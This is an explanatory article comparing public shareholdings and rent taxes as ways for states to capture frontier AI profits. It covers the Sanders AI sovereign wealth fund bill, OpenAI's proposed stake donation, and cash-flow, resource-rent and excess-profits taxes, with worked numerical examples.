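# Public shareholdings or rent taxes: how states could share in the profits of frontier AI

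## What an AI windfall is and how a state could claim part of it

A government that expects artificial intelligence to make a few companies extraordinarily profitable can claim part of the gain for the public in two main ways. It can own shares in the companies, or it can tax their profits above the return investors needed to put up the money. Oil-producing states have done both since the 1970s, often on the same oil field. In 2025 and 2026, American politicians, economists and technology executives began to argue about applying one or the other to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

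### Rent, normal return and quasi-rent

Investors expect to be paid for putting up money and bearing risk, so part of any company's profit is needed to attract their investment. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood call this part the normal return, which is the risk-adjusted return required to induce a particular investment. Any profit above the normal return is economic rent.

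Suppose investors put $100 million into a company and would have refused if they had expected a return of less than 10 percent. A year later the company has earned 40 percent. Of that profit, $10 million is the normal return. The other $30 million looks like rent, and it is rent if everyone could foresee the 40 percent return. In that case, the state could take nearly all of the $30 million and the investors would still have invested.

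Now suppose the investors had an even chance of earning 40 percent or losing 20 percent. The average return is 10 percent, which is what they required, so the venture contains no rent. But an official who examines the company after it succeeds sees the same company with the same $30 million. That money is a quasi-rent, which is profit that looks like rent once an investment has succeeded, even though the investors would not have invested without the prospect of it. Korinek and Lockwood regard telling rents from quasi-rents as the practical challenge in taxing rents.

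Many ventures contain some of each. *Theoretical Perspectives on Resource Tax Design* (Boadway and Keen, 2009) gives the example of a search for minerals that costs $10 million and has a one in ten chance of finding a deposit worth $160 million. Ten such searches cost $100 million and yield, on average, one find. The searchers together must keep $100 million of that find to break even, so the state can take at most $60 million. The paper likens exploration to research and development, and the comparison also applies to AI, where a company can spend billions on a model that nobody buys.

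The distinction between rent and quasi-rent matters because a tax on rent alone leaves investment decisions unchanged, while a tax on quasi-rent does not. Economists call the first kind of tax neutral. Investors would have invested without the rent, so they still invest when the state takes some of it.

### How large an AI windfall might be

A frontier AI windfall would be a very large economic rent earned by a handful of companies. It requires something to keep competitors out, because otherwise they copy the product, the price falls and the gain passes to customers. Korinek and Lockwood point to concentrated markets and to datasets that nobody can replicate. They also note that the makers of computing hardware may earn monopoly rents, in which case a claim on the model developers alone would miss part of the windfall.

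The barriers may not hold. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, observes in *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* that AI companies routinely overtake one another and then lose the lead just as quickly. If that continues, AI could transform the economy and still leave its developers with ordinary profits. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12*, which analyses the proposals to take AI shares, makes the related point that a tax paid in equity helps in only some of the scenarios in which AI transforms the economy.

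The available figures do not show clearly whether AI companies are making windfall profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, collected those available in June. OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, including $14 billion in 2026. In 2025 xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations on revenue of $3.2 billion. Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter, with revenue running at nearly $47 billion a year. The British magazine Prospect later reported that Anthropic had declared that profit, and that many industry watchers suspected careful accounting ahead of a public share sale.

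Stock-market values are much more encouraging. Prospect suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic could each be worth more than $1 trillion once listed. But a valuation is a forecast, and an investor who buys at that price pays for the expected rent in advance and can expect only a normal return. Any rent that does arrive has in effect already gone to whoever sold the shares. A state deciding in 2026 how to claim part of the windfall therefore had to plan for one that might be enormous or might never exist.

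### Public stakes and rent taxes

A public stake is a state's shareholding in a company or its direct share in a project. The state can buy a stake like any other investor. It can also convert government loans into equity, as the Trump administration has done, according to the American Action Forum. A company can donate shares, or the state can compel it to hand them over, which amounts to a tax paid in stock. The company issues new shares to the state instead of paying cash. If it has 100 million shares outstanding and issues another 100 million to the state, the state owns half the company and each existing share carries half its former claim on the profits.

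Owning shares can give a government money, control, or both. Ordinary shares usually carry votes, and a large holder can often demand a seat on the board. Non-voting shares bring only dividends and the proceeds of any sale. A "golden share" typically gives the government a veto over certain decisions but little or no part of the profit.

A rent tax gives the state part of the same profit without it owning shares. The purest form is the cash-flow tax, also called the Brown tax after the economist who described it in 1948. The state applies one rate to each year's receipts minus that year's spending, including spending on equipment. In a year when the company spends more than it receives, the state pays the company. Few governments like paying loss-making companies, and the resource rent tax avoids most of these payments. Under this tax, the company carries its losses forward with interest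 and pays nothing until it has recovered them all.

An excess-profits tax is cruder. It applies a high rate to whatever a company earns in a year above a set return on its capital. *Resource Rent Taxation* (Land 2008) describes how Papua New Guinea imposed one on the Panguna copper and gold mine in the 1970s, after the deposit proved richer than predicted and metal prices rose sharply. The country taxed income above a 15 percent return on capital at 70 percent, compared with a standard rate of one third. Because the tax is calculated one year at a time, a company can owe it for a good year even when that year's profits only begin to make up for several bad ones.

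The coin-toss company shows how much the treatment of losses matters. It turns $100 million into either $140 million or $80 million, with equal chances. For simplicity, its investors care only about the average outcome. All amounts are in end-of-year money, with interest at 10 percent.

| Tax | State receives after success | State receives after failure | Investors' average return |
|---|---|---|---|
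| Cash-flow tax at 50% | $15 million | –$15 million | 10% |
| Resource rent tax at 50%, with unused losses refunded at the end | $15 million | –$15 million | 10% |
| Excess-profits tax at 50% above a 10% return, no relief for losses | $15 million | nothing | 2.5% |
| Tax on revenue at 5% | $7 million | $4 million | 4.5% |

Under the cash-flow tax, the state puts in $50 million at the start and takes half of the proceeds, which is either $70 million or $40 million. That money would have grown to $55 million elsewhere, so the state ends up $15 million ahead or $15 million behind. On average it gets nothing, as it should, because this company had no rent to tax. If the 40 percent return had been certain, the same tax would have raised $15 million every time. The excess-profits tax collects $15 million when the investment succeeds but shares none of the loss when it fails, so investors, who needed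 a 10 percent return, don't invest. A resource rent tax deters investment in the same way if the state doesn't refund losses that remain when a project closes.

Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row is a tax on revenue, which is due whether or not the company makes a profit. At 5 percent, it would have added $160 million to xAI's loss in 2025. Taxes on tokens (the units of text in which AI companies meter use), chips and electricity work in the same way. Current proposals include Senator Elizabeth Warren's fee on data centres' electricity, described in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026), and Senator Ron Wyden's excise tax on new data centres, reported in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* (Gordon and Patel).

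Some of these levies may be good policy for other reasons. Data centres strain power grids, for example, and somebody has to pay for that. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) accept token taxes on consumers as a form of sales tax in *The future of tax policy*, a plain-language version of their work, but warn that taxes on computing hardware would discourage investment. However, none of these levies falls specifically on rent, and a company can owe them for years before it earns any.

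The ordinary corporate income tax falls between the two families. It is charged on profit, so a loss-making company generally owes nothing, but it usually allows no deduction for the return that shareholders require, so it also taxes part of the normal return. Korinek and Lockwood think that better-designed deductions could make it a reasonable way to tax rents.

### Why petroleum is the usual comparison

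Oil has produced some of the largest and longest-lasting rents that governments have taxed. Boadway and Keen report that between 2000 and 2007 petroleum supplied on average 26 percent of government revenue in Norway, 72 percent in Saudi Arabia and 78 percent in Nigeria. They write that the money often comes from so few fields that governments negotiate terms with particular companies more than they apply a general rule. A state facing four or five AI developers would be in much the same position.

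Oil also resembles AI in its timing. Companies spend heavily for years before any revenue arrives, and most of that spending is sunk, meaning they can't recover it by using the assets for something else. A government therefore has an incentive to promise light taxes before the investment and raise them once the oil platform is built. Investors know this and may invest less as a result. Boadway and Keen stress that the problem can arise even when everyone acts in good faith.

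States have claimed part of the profits from oil and gas for decades. Britain introduced a special tax on the profits of its large North Sea fields in 1975, and Norway has combined heavy taxation with direct state ownership. Because states mix taxes and ownership, neither the tax rate nor the size of the shareholding shows how much the public gets. The usual measure is government take, the share of a project's net value that reaches the state through both. A state that taxes away half of a field's net value and owns a fifth of what is left has a take of 60 percent. A paper for the United Nations tax committee (2016) would also count benefits such as roads that the company builds and workers it trains, but the narrower measure is more useful for comparing a stake with a tax.

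AI models differ from oil in two ways that weaken the comparison. Outside the United States, the state almost always owns the oil in the ground, whereas it does not own AI models. A company can also move a model to a country with lower taxes, which it cannot do with an oilfield.

### How the question reached politics

In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to plan an American sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state. His administration then took stakes in Intel and several mining and quantum-computing companies, and a golden share in US Steel. By June 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put the number of companies at roughly 20. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. On June 2 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a tax paid in shares. David Sacks, Trump's former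 adviser on AI, attacked the idea as nationalization on June 5, and hours later Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested that his company and its main rivals each hand over 5 percent.

Three positions have emerged. The first favours public shares, though its supporters disagree about how to get them. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue for a compulsory tax and consider a voluntary gift of shares a mistake. Sanders adopted their framework, while Trump and Altman prefer a deal. The second position is that the state should tax the rents without taking shares. Korinek and Lockwood supply much of its theory, but they also see public shareholdings as useful insurance against an uncertain future, so the first two positions overlap. The third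 is that the state should make no special claim on AI companies. The American Action Forum supports this position as far as shares are concerned, arguing that a government with seats on every board would weaken competition.

Part of this disagreement may be over labels, because under some conditions a shareholding and a rent tax give the state the same money in the same years. The first question is how far that equivalence holds. The second is whether a treasury can collect a share of AI companies' profits as it does with those of an oilfield. Norway and Britain drew similar oil from the same sea under different arrangements, and comparing their receipts is about as close to an experiment as the subject offers. Other disputes are about how governments behave: what they do with the companies they own, whether they regulate an industry more gently once they have money in it, and whether a stake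 or a tax outlasts the government that set it up. The last question is how to spend the money, because a state can collect a windfall efficiently and still damage its other industries and its own institutions when it spends it.

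## The case for public shares in AI companies

Advocates of public shares usually begin by pointing out that AI companies trained their models on books, songs, photographs, computer code and online conversations, often without asking or paying the people who produced them. According to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*, Senator Sanders told the Senate on June 1, 2026 that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, so "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity". He proposed to tax the companies' stock, which he called "far more valuable" than their profits.

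Sanders took the design from two American law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who proposed in *Sharing the Algorithm* in 2025 that AI companies pay a tax in shares. They want the dividends to compensate the people whose work the companies copied and to support workers who lose their jobs to AI. Votes would give the public a say over systems that discriminate, and the transfer itself would reduce the concentration of wealth. They cite a settlement that an American judge approved in March 2025, in which the face-recognition company Clearview AI compensated the people it had harmed with a 23 percent stake.

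The comparison with oil is weak because states own oilfields but not AI models. The argument from data partly strengthens it, because if the public supplied the raw material for the models, it also has something to charge for. But this argument supports a 5 percent stake as much as a 50 percent one. It also fits poorly with who would pay and who would benefit under Sanders's bill. People all over the world wrote the text that the models learned from, but his fund would pay only Americans. The bill would also tax chipmakers, which did not train the models on that text.

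### A tax paid in shares

Bearer-Friend and Polcz would impose a one-time tax on each company that owns generative AI, payable in newly issued shares. Congress would first have to define AI, and companies would try to fall outside any definition. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would therefore let the Treasury write the definition and revise it as companies found ways around it. To decide which companies owe the tax, officials could use what a company tells investors, customers and journalists about its products. Large buyers of AI would have to report their purchases, so that officials did not depend on the taxpayer's word. Companies with little revenue could be exempt. A chipmaker could owe the tax if enough of its revenue came from AI companies.

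The simplest way for a company to give the state a stake is to issue new shares in proportion to those outstanding, class by class. Suppose a company has 90 million ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 million founders' shares with ten votes each. To give the state a tenth of the company, the company would issue it 10 million new ordinary shares and about 1.1 million new founders' shares. The state would then have a tenth of the votes as well as a tenth of the profits. Private investors holding the same shares would be its allies, because they want the same dividends.

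This method gives the state a stake in all of the company's business, including the parts unrelated to AI. Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider letting a company move its AI into a separate entity and hand over shares in that entity instead. They warn that the company could then manipulate the value of those shares more easily, because no outside investors would hold the same kind of shares and keep watch. Congress could also design a new security with whatever voting rights, board seats and dividends it chose.

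They leave the tax rate to politics, but they want to levy the tax only once so that the state does not gain a controlling interest. If a company issued the state new shares equal to 5 percent of its total every year, the state would own more than half of it in the fifteenth year. The shares could go directly to citizens, who would mostly be passive owners. If the aim is to influence the companies, a public fund with an appointed or elected board would do better. The fund would keep its shares and borrow against them when it needed cash.

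The economist Dean Baker had made a related proposal in 2014 and 2017, summarised in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* by the Michigan tax scholar Avi-Yonah. Baker regards the corporate income tax as a partnership in which the government takes 21 percent of a company's profit and bears part of its losses through deductions in later years. He would replace the tax with a 21 percent shareholding. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would keep the tax and add the shareholding, which would give the government a much larger share of profits. If the state owned half of a company that earned $100, it would collect $21 in tax and own half of the remaining $79, for a total of $60.50.

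### What the Sanders bill would do

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, the chips and computers that go into them, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The $200 million threshold is a sixteenth of xAI's 2025 revenue, so the bill would cover far more than the few companies at the frontier.

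The bill requires a company to issue as many new shares as it already has outstanding, so that immediately after payment the Treasury holds 50 percent of all shares, in the same mix of classes as before. The phrase "a 50 percent tax on stock" could also mean issuing new shares equal to half of those outstanding, but that would give the state only a third of the company. The company can't pay with existing stock, as the American Action Forum notes in *An End to AI Competition*. A company that underpaid would owe enough stock to bring the state's holding to 60 percent.

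Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the company would have to give the state another share for every new share it issued to investors or employees. Suppose it sells shares to pay for a $10 billion data centre. The state will own half of the data centre's value, and the new investors need $10 billion of value to get their money back, so the existing private shareholders are worse off unless the data centre is worth at least $20 billion. This problem does not arise if the company pays from past profits or by borrowing, because the state then bears half of the cost through its shares. The rule would therefore do the most harm to companies that still depend on investors for cash.

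A company with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. The separated AI company could not share directors or enter a joint venture with a non-AI company, and no business outside AI could hold it. Read literally, that last condition would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI.

An independent commission of seven would manage the shares. The president would choose its members from lists that congressional leaders supply, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commission would elect as many directors to each company's board as its votes allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it elected could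 pursue those goals even at the expense of the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

### How much money the fund would provide

The sponsors' summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the fund's value at $7 trillion. Each year the bill would allow Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average value, less running costs. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. Congress could also spend the money on health care, education, housing and the environment, but that would leave less for direct payments.

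A $7 trillion fund that owns half of each company requires companies worth $14 trillion in total. Bearer-Friend and Polcz write in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that OpenAI and Anthropic each planned a trillion-dollar share offering for the fall of 2026. If each company were worth $1 trillion, half of both would be worth $1 trillion. The other $6 trillion would have to come from the rest of the industry, probably in large part from chipmakers and the AI businesses of the big technology groups. The estimate also uses market values from before investors had to account for a commission that could put other goals ahead of profit.

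OpenAI had made a much more modest proposal in April, two months before the Sanders bill. Its 13-page policy paper also called for robot taxes and a four-day week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The proposed Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings, including people who own no investments. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents OpenAI's ideas as a way to start a conversation. The company had by then been discussing a fund with the White House for more than a year and might donate between 1 and 5 percent of its equity, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. In July Altman suggested that the other leading companies do the same, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all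 AI companies to give the US government*.

The table compares the two plans, assuming that OpenAI is worth $1 trillion and that the state pays out 5 percent of its holding each year.

| Holding | Value | Yearly payout | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of all companies under the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | about $1,030 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | about $103 |
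| 50% of OpenAI | $500 billion | $25 billion | about $74 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | about $7 |

A donation of shares by OpenAI alone would pay each American about $7 a year. The stake is a tenth of the size Sanders wants, but limiting the plan to one company reduces the payment even more. Even half of OpenAI would pay each person only $74 a year.

### Where the administration and the companies stand

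Trump prefers a deal to a tax. In June he said that a public stake would make Americans rich (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026). According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, which relies on reporting by Semafor, his officials discussed putting the shares into a sovereign wealth fund or into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. As of July the White House had released no details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

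Sanders lists three industry supporters in his bill, but none has endorsed a compulsory 50 percent levy. Besides OpenAI, he quotes Anthropic, which has proposed national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, who called for the federal government to send people cheques and did not mention shares.

Only the broadest version of public co-ownership has the "bipartisan consensus" that Polcz and Bearer-Friend claimed for the idea in August. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) gave Sanders's bill little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. The voluntary alternative also uses the word "shares" but otherwise has little in common with the bill.

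Bearer-Friend and Polcz regard a voluntary deal as a form of corruption. They expect Trump and Altman to agree privately on non-voting shares or a portion of revenue, and they suspect that the companies would receive lighter regulation in return. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* also raised the possibility that Altman wants Trump's friendship or government contracts. A tax would at least treat all the companies alike and set out its terms in public. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think that AI companies might come to prefer a tax, because a law is more predictable than a president's demands. But a company seems unlikely to give up half its stock for predictability when it could make a deal and give up only 5 percent.

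### Claiming profits before they arrive

The main financial argument for shares is that they can be valuable to the state before the company makes a profit. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that technology companies such as Amazon and Uber lost money for years while building their markets. A tax on profits collects nothing in those years, and the company can usually deduct its losses from later profits. OpenAI expects to lose money until 2029, yet a half stake in it would be worth $500 billion at a trillion-dollar valuation. A state that receives its shares free gets a claim on future profits that ordinary investors have to pay for.

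But the state also takes part of what investors put in. A company that had just raised $10 billion and could expect only a normal return would be worth $10 billion and contain no economic rent, yet the Sanders bill would still take half of it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that investment would fall somewhat. They think enthusiasm for AI is probably strong enough to withstand the tax, though they admit that any such forecast is speculative.

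Avi-Yonah's first objection is that the shares may not produce any cash. AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so a government that wanted to spend the money would have to sell shares, which would shrink its stake. The Sanders bill makes this harder by forbidding any payout from the fund that requires a sale. To supply the $350 billion through dividends alone, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive the other half. OpenAI, which expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, would have to distribute $50 billion of that each year.

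Selling shares would work better than Avi-Yonah allows when he suggests that there may eventually be no revenue left. If the fund sold a twentieth of its holding each year, its 50 percent stake would take about 14 years to fall to 25 percent. As long as the companies grew in value by a little over 5 percent a year, the remaining shares would be worth as much as the original ones. The state would lose votes, however, and in *Sharing the Algorithm* Bearer-Friend and Polcz ruled out trading the shares for that reason. More recently they have written that a fund with half of each company could sell shares regularly without reducing its influence. That can't be right for long, because a fund that starts at 50 percent falls below it with its first sale.

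Borrowing against the shares would preserve the votes but make the state's position riskier. If AI shares fell, the fund would bear half of the loss in market value, even though the government would have paid nothing for its shares, and the government would still owe any money it had borrowed against them. The bill's sponsors, by contrast, say that the companies and not the government would bear the losses.

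### Following the company abroad

A multinational company can often report its profits in a country that taxes them lightly. It gains much less from doing so when the state owns shares in the parent company, because the parent's value includes the profits of its foreign subsidiaries. A share levy also reaches investors whom the United States can't easily tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz give the example of a Saudi sovereign wealth fund that has invested in an American AI company. The United States can't impose a wealth tax on the fund, but when the company issues new shares to the US government, the fund's stake loses value along with those of the other shareholders.

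A company that moved its headquarters abroad to avoid the Sanders bill would generally still count as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of the new parent. The same would apply if its managers stayed in the United States along with at least a quarter of its employees, payroll, assets or income.

Splitting up the technology groups would create another way to keep profits from the state. If Google's shareholders received shares in a separate AI company, they would own all of Google but only half of the AI company. They would gain if the AI company sold its services to Google too cheaply, because the profit would then go to Google, where the state had no stake. The bill's ban on shared directors would help prevent this. The commission's directors would help too, but they would have to judge whether the prices were fair. Tax inspectors already face the same task when multinationals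 trade with their own subsidiaries.

This advantage belongs mainly to the United States. Congress can order an American corporation such as OpenAI to issue shares, but France can't, and Congress would have little hope of collecting shares from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Other countries that wanted a stake in American AI companies would have to buy one.

### Insurance against falling wages

Korinek and Lockwood support public shareholdings for a different reason. Governments in rich countries depend heavily on taxing wages, and AI may shift income from workers to the owners of companies. In their model, as capital's share of income approaches 100%, the most that a wage tax can raise falls towards zero as a share of the economy. Public shares would pay most in that situation. If AI disappoints, the shares return little, but the government can still tax wages.

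Suppose a country's income is $100, with $60 going to wages and $40 to profits. A 30 percent tax on wages raises $18. If AI changes the split to $30 of wages and $70 of profits, the same tax raises only $9. If the state also owned a fifth of all companies, its share of the profits would rise from $8 to $14. Its total income would then fall from $26 to $23, which is much easier to manage than losing half.

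Revenue from a tax on profits would rise in the same way, so the example favours shares only over a system that taxes capital lightly. Korinek and Lockwood think the present system taxes capital lightly, which is partly why they see value in equity. The insurance also depends on owning the right companies. A fund invested mainly in AI developers would pay little if competition drove down their profits and the gains went to the businesses that use their models.

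They also don't endorse Sanders's levy. They write of governments "converting tax revenues into ownership stakes", which means paying for the shares. A surprise tax on existing wealth looks efficient in their model, because the owners have already invested and can't undo it. But they call it impractical, because investors who have seen the state take property once will fear that it may do so again. A state that bought shares at the market price would avoid that fear. It could expect only a normal return on average, but the shares could still be worth buying as insurance, because they would provide income when wage taxes failed.

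### A public voice in the boardroom

Shares can carry votes, which a tax cannot. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect public representatives to learn of a company's plans earlier than a regulator would and to influence decisions before they cause harm. They accept that the fund might earn less. American public pension funds, which together hold $5.3 trillion, often earn lower returns than private funds because they have other priorities, and this does not particularly worry Bearer-Friend and Polcz. But lower returns weaken the financial case for public shares, since a commission that made a company delay a profitable model would reduce the payments the fund could make. A government that cared mainly about those payments would have the opposite incentive, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) warns that it would want the companies to grow.

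Avi-Yonah objects that the votes would be too weak. He thinks regulation is the main reason to want a stake, and he would give the government a golden share, like those that Britain and other countries have used to oversee privatised utilities. His criticism applies to *Sharing the Algorithm*, where the public has a minority holding and limited rights, but less well to the Sanders bill. With half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority of shareholders, and it would need only a few allies to pass its own.

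Even so, the bill may not deliver the power Sanders most wants. "The American people must have the ability to slow it down," he said of AI in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so an effective slowdown would have to include every developer. But the bill forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate competing companies. This clause protects competition, and it could also prevent the commission from telling all AI developers to pause at once.

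Avi-Yonah also expects voters to blame the government if a company it partly owns causes serious harm. Shareholders generally aren't legally liable for what their companies do, but politicians could still lose votes over it. He thinks this could discourage governments from taking a stake. He offers no evidence that voters would react this way, and they might well blame a government that had merely failed to regulate. Still, the risk grows with the size of the stake. A government with 5 percent of OpenAI and no vote could plausibly deny responsibility for the company's models, while one with half the votes and its own directors could not.

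Avi-Yonah thinks the dangers of AI may require more than any shareholding can provide. He points to the American tradition of treating railways, power companies and even ice plants as public utilities. Officials controlled prices and supervised the companies, which often remained privately owned. If regulators can exercise that kind of control without owning shares, the state needs the shares only for the money, which it may be able to raise through a tax instead.

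## The case for taxing AI rents

A state that wants money from AI companies without helping to run them can tax them. Economists have reason to recommend a tax on rent because most taxes make some worthwhile investments unprofitable, but a tax that falls only on rent does not.

### Why a rent tax leaves good investments alone

If the state takes a fraction t of an investment's rent, the company keeps the rest:

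rent after tax = (1 − t) × rent before tax

An investment that was worth making before a rent tax is still worth making after it, as long as the rate is below 100 percent. Boadway and Keen add that a single tax rate reduces the value of every option by the same proportion, so the best option before tax is still the best after tax.

Suppose an AI company can train a small model that costs $100 million and earns $150 million, or a large one that costs $345 million and earns $400 million, with the normal return included in the costs. Without a tax, the company would choose the large model, because its rent is $55 million and the small model's is $50 million. A 50 percent rent tax halves both amounts, so the company still trains the large model. A 5 percent tax on revenue would take $20 million from the large model and $7.5 million from the small one, so the company would make more by training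 the small one.

Lund's *Rent Taxation for Nonrenewable Resources* explains such distortions by comparing how a tax treats an extra dollar of revenue and an extra dollar of cost. Under a 50 percent rent tax, the state takes 50 cents of the revenue and bears 50 cents of the cost, so the two effects cancel out. Under the revenue tax, the company keeps 95 cents of the revenue but pays the whole dollar of cost, so it turns down any spending that would bring in less than about $1.05 per dollar spent.

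Lund also mentions that even a rent tax would discourage investment if companies started only projects that promised a certain minimum amount of rent, as some economists think oil companies do. An AI developer with few senior researchers might do the same, because it can't pursue every profitable idea at once.

### Three ways to collect it

Measuring each year's rent is difficult, because officials would have to know how much value a company's assets had lost during the year. Boadway and Keen consider this virtually impossible for mining companies, which own intangible assets such as the results of exploration. A trained AI model would be at least as hard to value. A practical rent tax is therefore designed so that the total amount taxed matches the rent over the whole life of an investment, though not necessarily in each year.

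Suppose a company spends $100 million on a model in the first year, earns $55 million from it in the second and $121 million in the third, and then retires it. There is no uncertainty, and the cost of capital is 10 percent a year. Discounted to the first year, the earnings are worth $50 million and $100 million, which leaves a rent of $50 million after subtracting the $100 million spent. The tax rate is 50 percent.

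The Brown tax applies the rate t to each year's revenue R minus all of that year's spending C:

T = t × (R − C)

In the first year T is minus $50 million, so the state pays the company $50 million. The state then collects $27.5 million and $60.5 million. The company can't deduct interest on its loans, because it has already deducted everything the loans paid for.

The resource rent tax, which the economists Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed in 1975, avoids the first payment. The company keeps a running balance B, which earns interest at a rate i:

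B this year = (1 + i) × B last year + (R − C)

The company owes nothing while the balance is negative. When the balance turns positive, it pays T = t × B and starts again from zero. With interest at 10 percent, the balance is minus $100 million in the first year and minus $55 million in the second. In the third year it reaches $60.5 million, and the company pays $30.25 million.

An excess-profits tax starts from the profit in the company's accounts, P, and subtracts an allowed return r on the capital K that the company has not yet written off:

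T = t × (P − r × K), or nothing if P is less than r × K

Suppose the company writes off half of the model in each of the two years in which it earns money. In the second year, its profit is $5 million, which is $5 million less than the $10 million allowed return on $100 million. In the third year, its profit is $71 million and the allowed return on the remaining $50 million is $5 million. The company pays half of the $66 million excess, or $33 million.

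| Tax at 50% | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total in year-1 money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown tax | –$50m | $27.5m | $60.5m | $25m |
| Resource rent tax | 0 | 0 | $30.25m | $25m |
| Excess-profits tax, shortfall ignored | 0 | 0 | $33m | $27.3m |
| Excess-profits tax, shortfall carried forward with interest | 0 | 0 | $30.25m | $25m |

The excess-profits tax collects too much if it ignores the second-year shortfall. Even this small difference can stop an investment that only just breaks even. If the model earned $60.5 million in the third year, there would be no rent. The Brown tax and the resource rent tax would then collect nothing overall, while the excess-profits tax would charge $2.75 million, so the company would not train the model.

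Carrying the shortfall forward with interest solves this problem. Boadway and Keen show that the total tax is then the same however quickly the company writes off the model. A faster write-off reduces the tax in the early years, but it also leaves less capital on which to claim the allowed return later. In *Excess Profit Taxes*, an International Monetary Fund paper, Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon (2022) favour a permanent tax of this kind, which could eventually replace the corporate income tax. Governments have more often used excess-profits taxes as emergency measures, as several countries did around the First World War. Hebous and colleagues warn that temporary taxes are more likely to affect investment.

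They estimate that a 10 percent excess-profits tax on multinationals everywhere, on top of existing taxes, would raise about 16 percent of what corporate income taxes now raise worldwide. Rents also appear to be large in Australia. The economist Chris Murphy calculated that they make up 54 percent of the country's corporate tax base, according to the Centre for Independent Studies' *Cashflow Tax for Australia* (2025), which criticises a proposed cashflow tax. But much of that rent comes from land and minerals, so the figure is weak evidence about AI companies.

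### Why rents matter more as wages shrink

About three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a survey for Vanderbilt University. Korinek and Lockwood give a formula for the most that a wage tax can raise. If a is capital's share of income and e measures how strongly people change their hours when their take-home pay changes, then

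highest possible revenue ÷ output = (1 − a) ÷ (1 + e × (1 − a))

With e at 0.5 and capital's share at one third, roughly its present level, a wage tax could raise at most 50 percent of output. If capital's share rose to 90 percent, the maximum would fall below 10 percent. The comparison shows how far the tax base could shrink, though neither maximum is a sensible target.

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, AI replaces much human labour, but people still do most of the consuming. For this stage, they propose mainly a consumption tax, supplemented by a rent tax. A consumption tax collects money from wages, old savings and rents when people spend them. Tax evasion and administrative costs limit how high it can go, but a rent tax can then raise more revenue without discouraging investment.

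Separating rent from the normal return may not be worth the effort when capital earns only a third of income, but it becomes more worthwhile as capital's share grows. Korinek and Lockwood expect rents from radio spectrum, satellite orbits, market power and unique datasets. They warn that some assets are scarce only temporarily. A high tax on advanced chips during a shortage, for example, would discourage companies from building the factories that could end it.

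They would exempt the normal return in this first stage because taxing it penalises people who save. Someone who saves $100 at 5 percent interest has $432 after 30 years. A 30 percent tax on each year's return reduces this to $281, a loss of 35 percent, while someone who spends the $100 at once loses nothing. A consumption tax takes the same proportion from both. In their model, a government can replace any tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax and leave nobody worse off. They make an exception if the government can't raise consumption taxes far enough and wealth is very unequal.

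In the second stage, AI systems absorb a growing share of what they produce, perhaps because they or their owners keep reinvesting it. A consumption tax misses that output, so the state has to tax AI capital itself, including its normal return. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose AI capital turns $100 million into $120 million each year, after the AI's own spending. A 4 percent tax collects $4.8 million in the first year and leaves $115.2 million to grow. A 20 percent tax collects $24 million but leaves only $96 million, so its revenue shrinks each year. From the tenth year on, the 4 percent tax raises more than the 20 percent tax.

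In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 percent a year. In an example where people are less willing to postpone consumption, it rises to about 11 percent. Governments could tax rents at a much higher rate, close to 100 percent, if officials could identify them.

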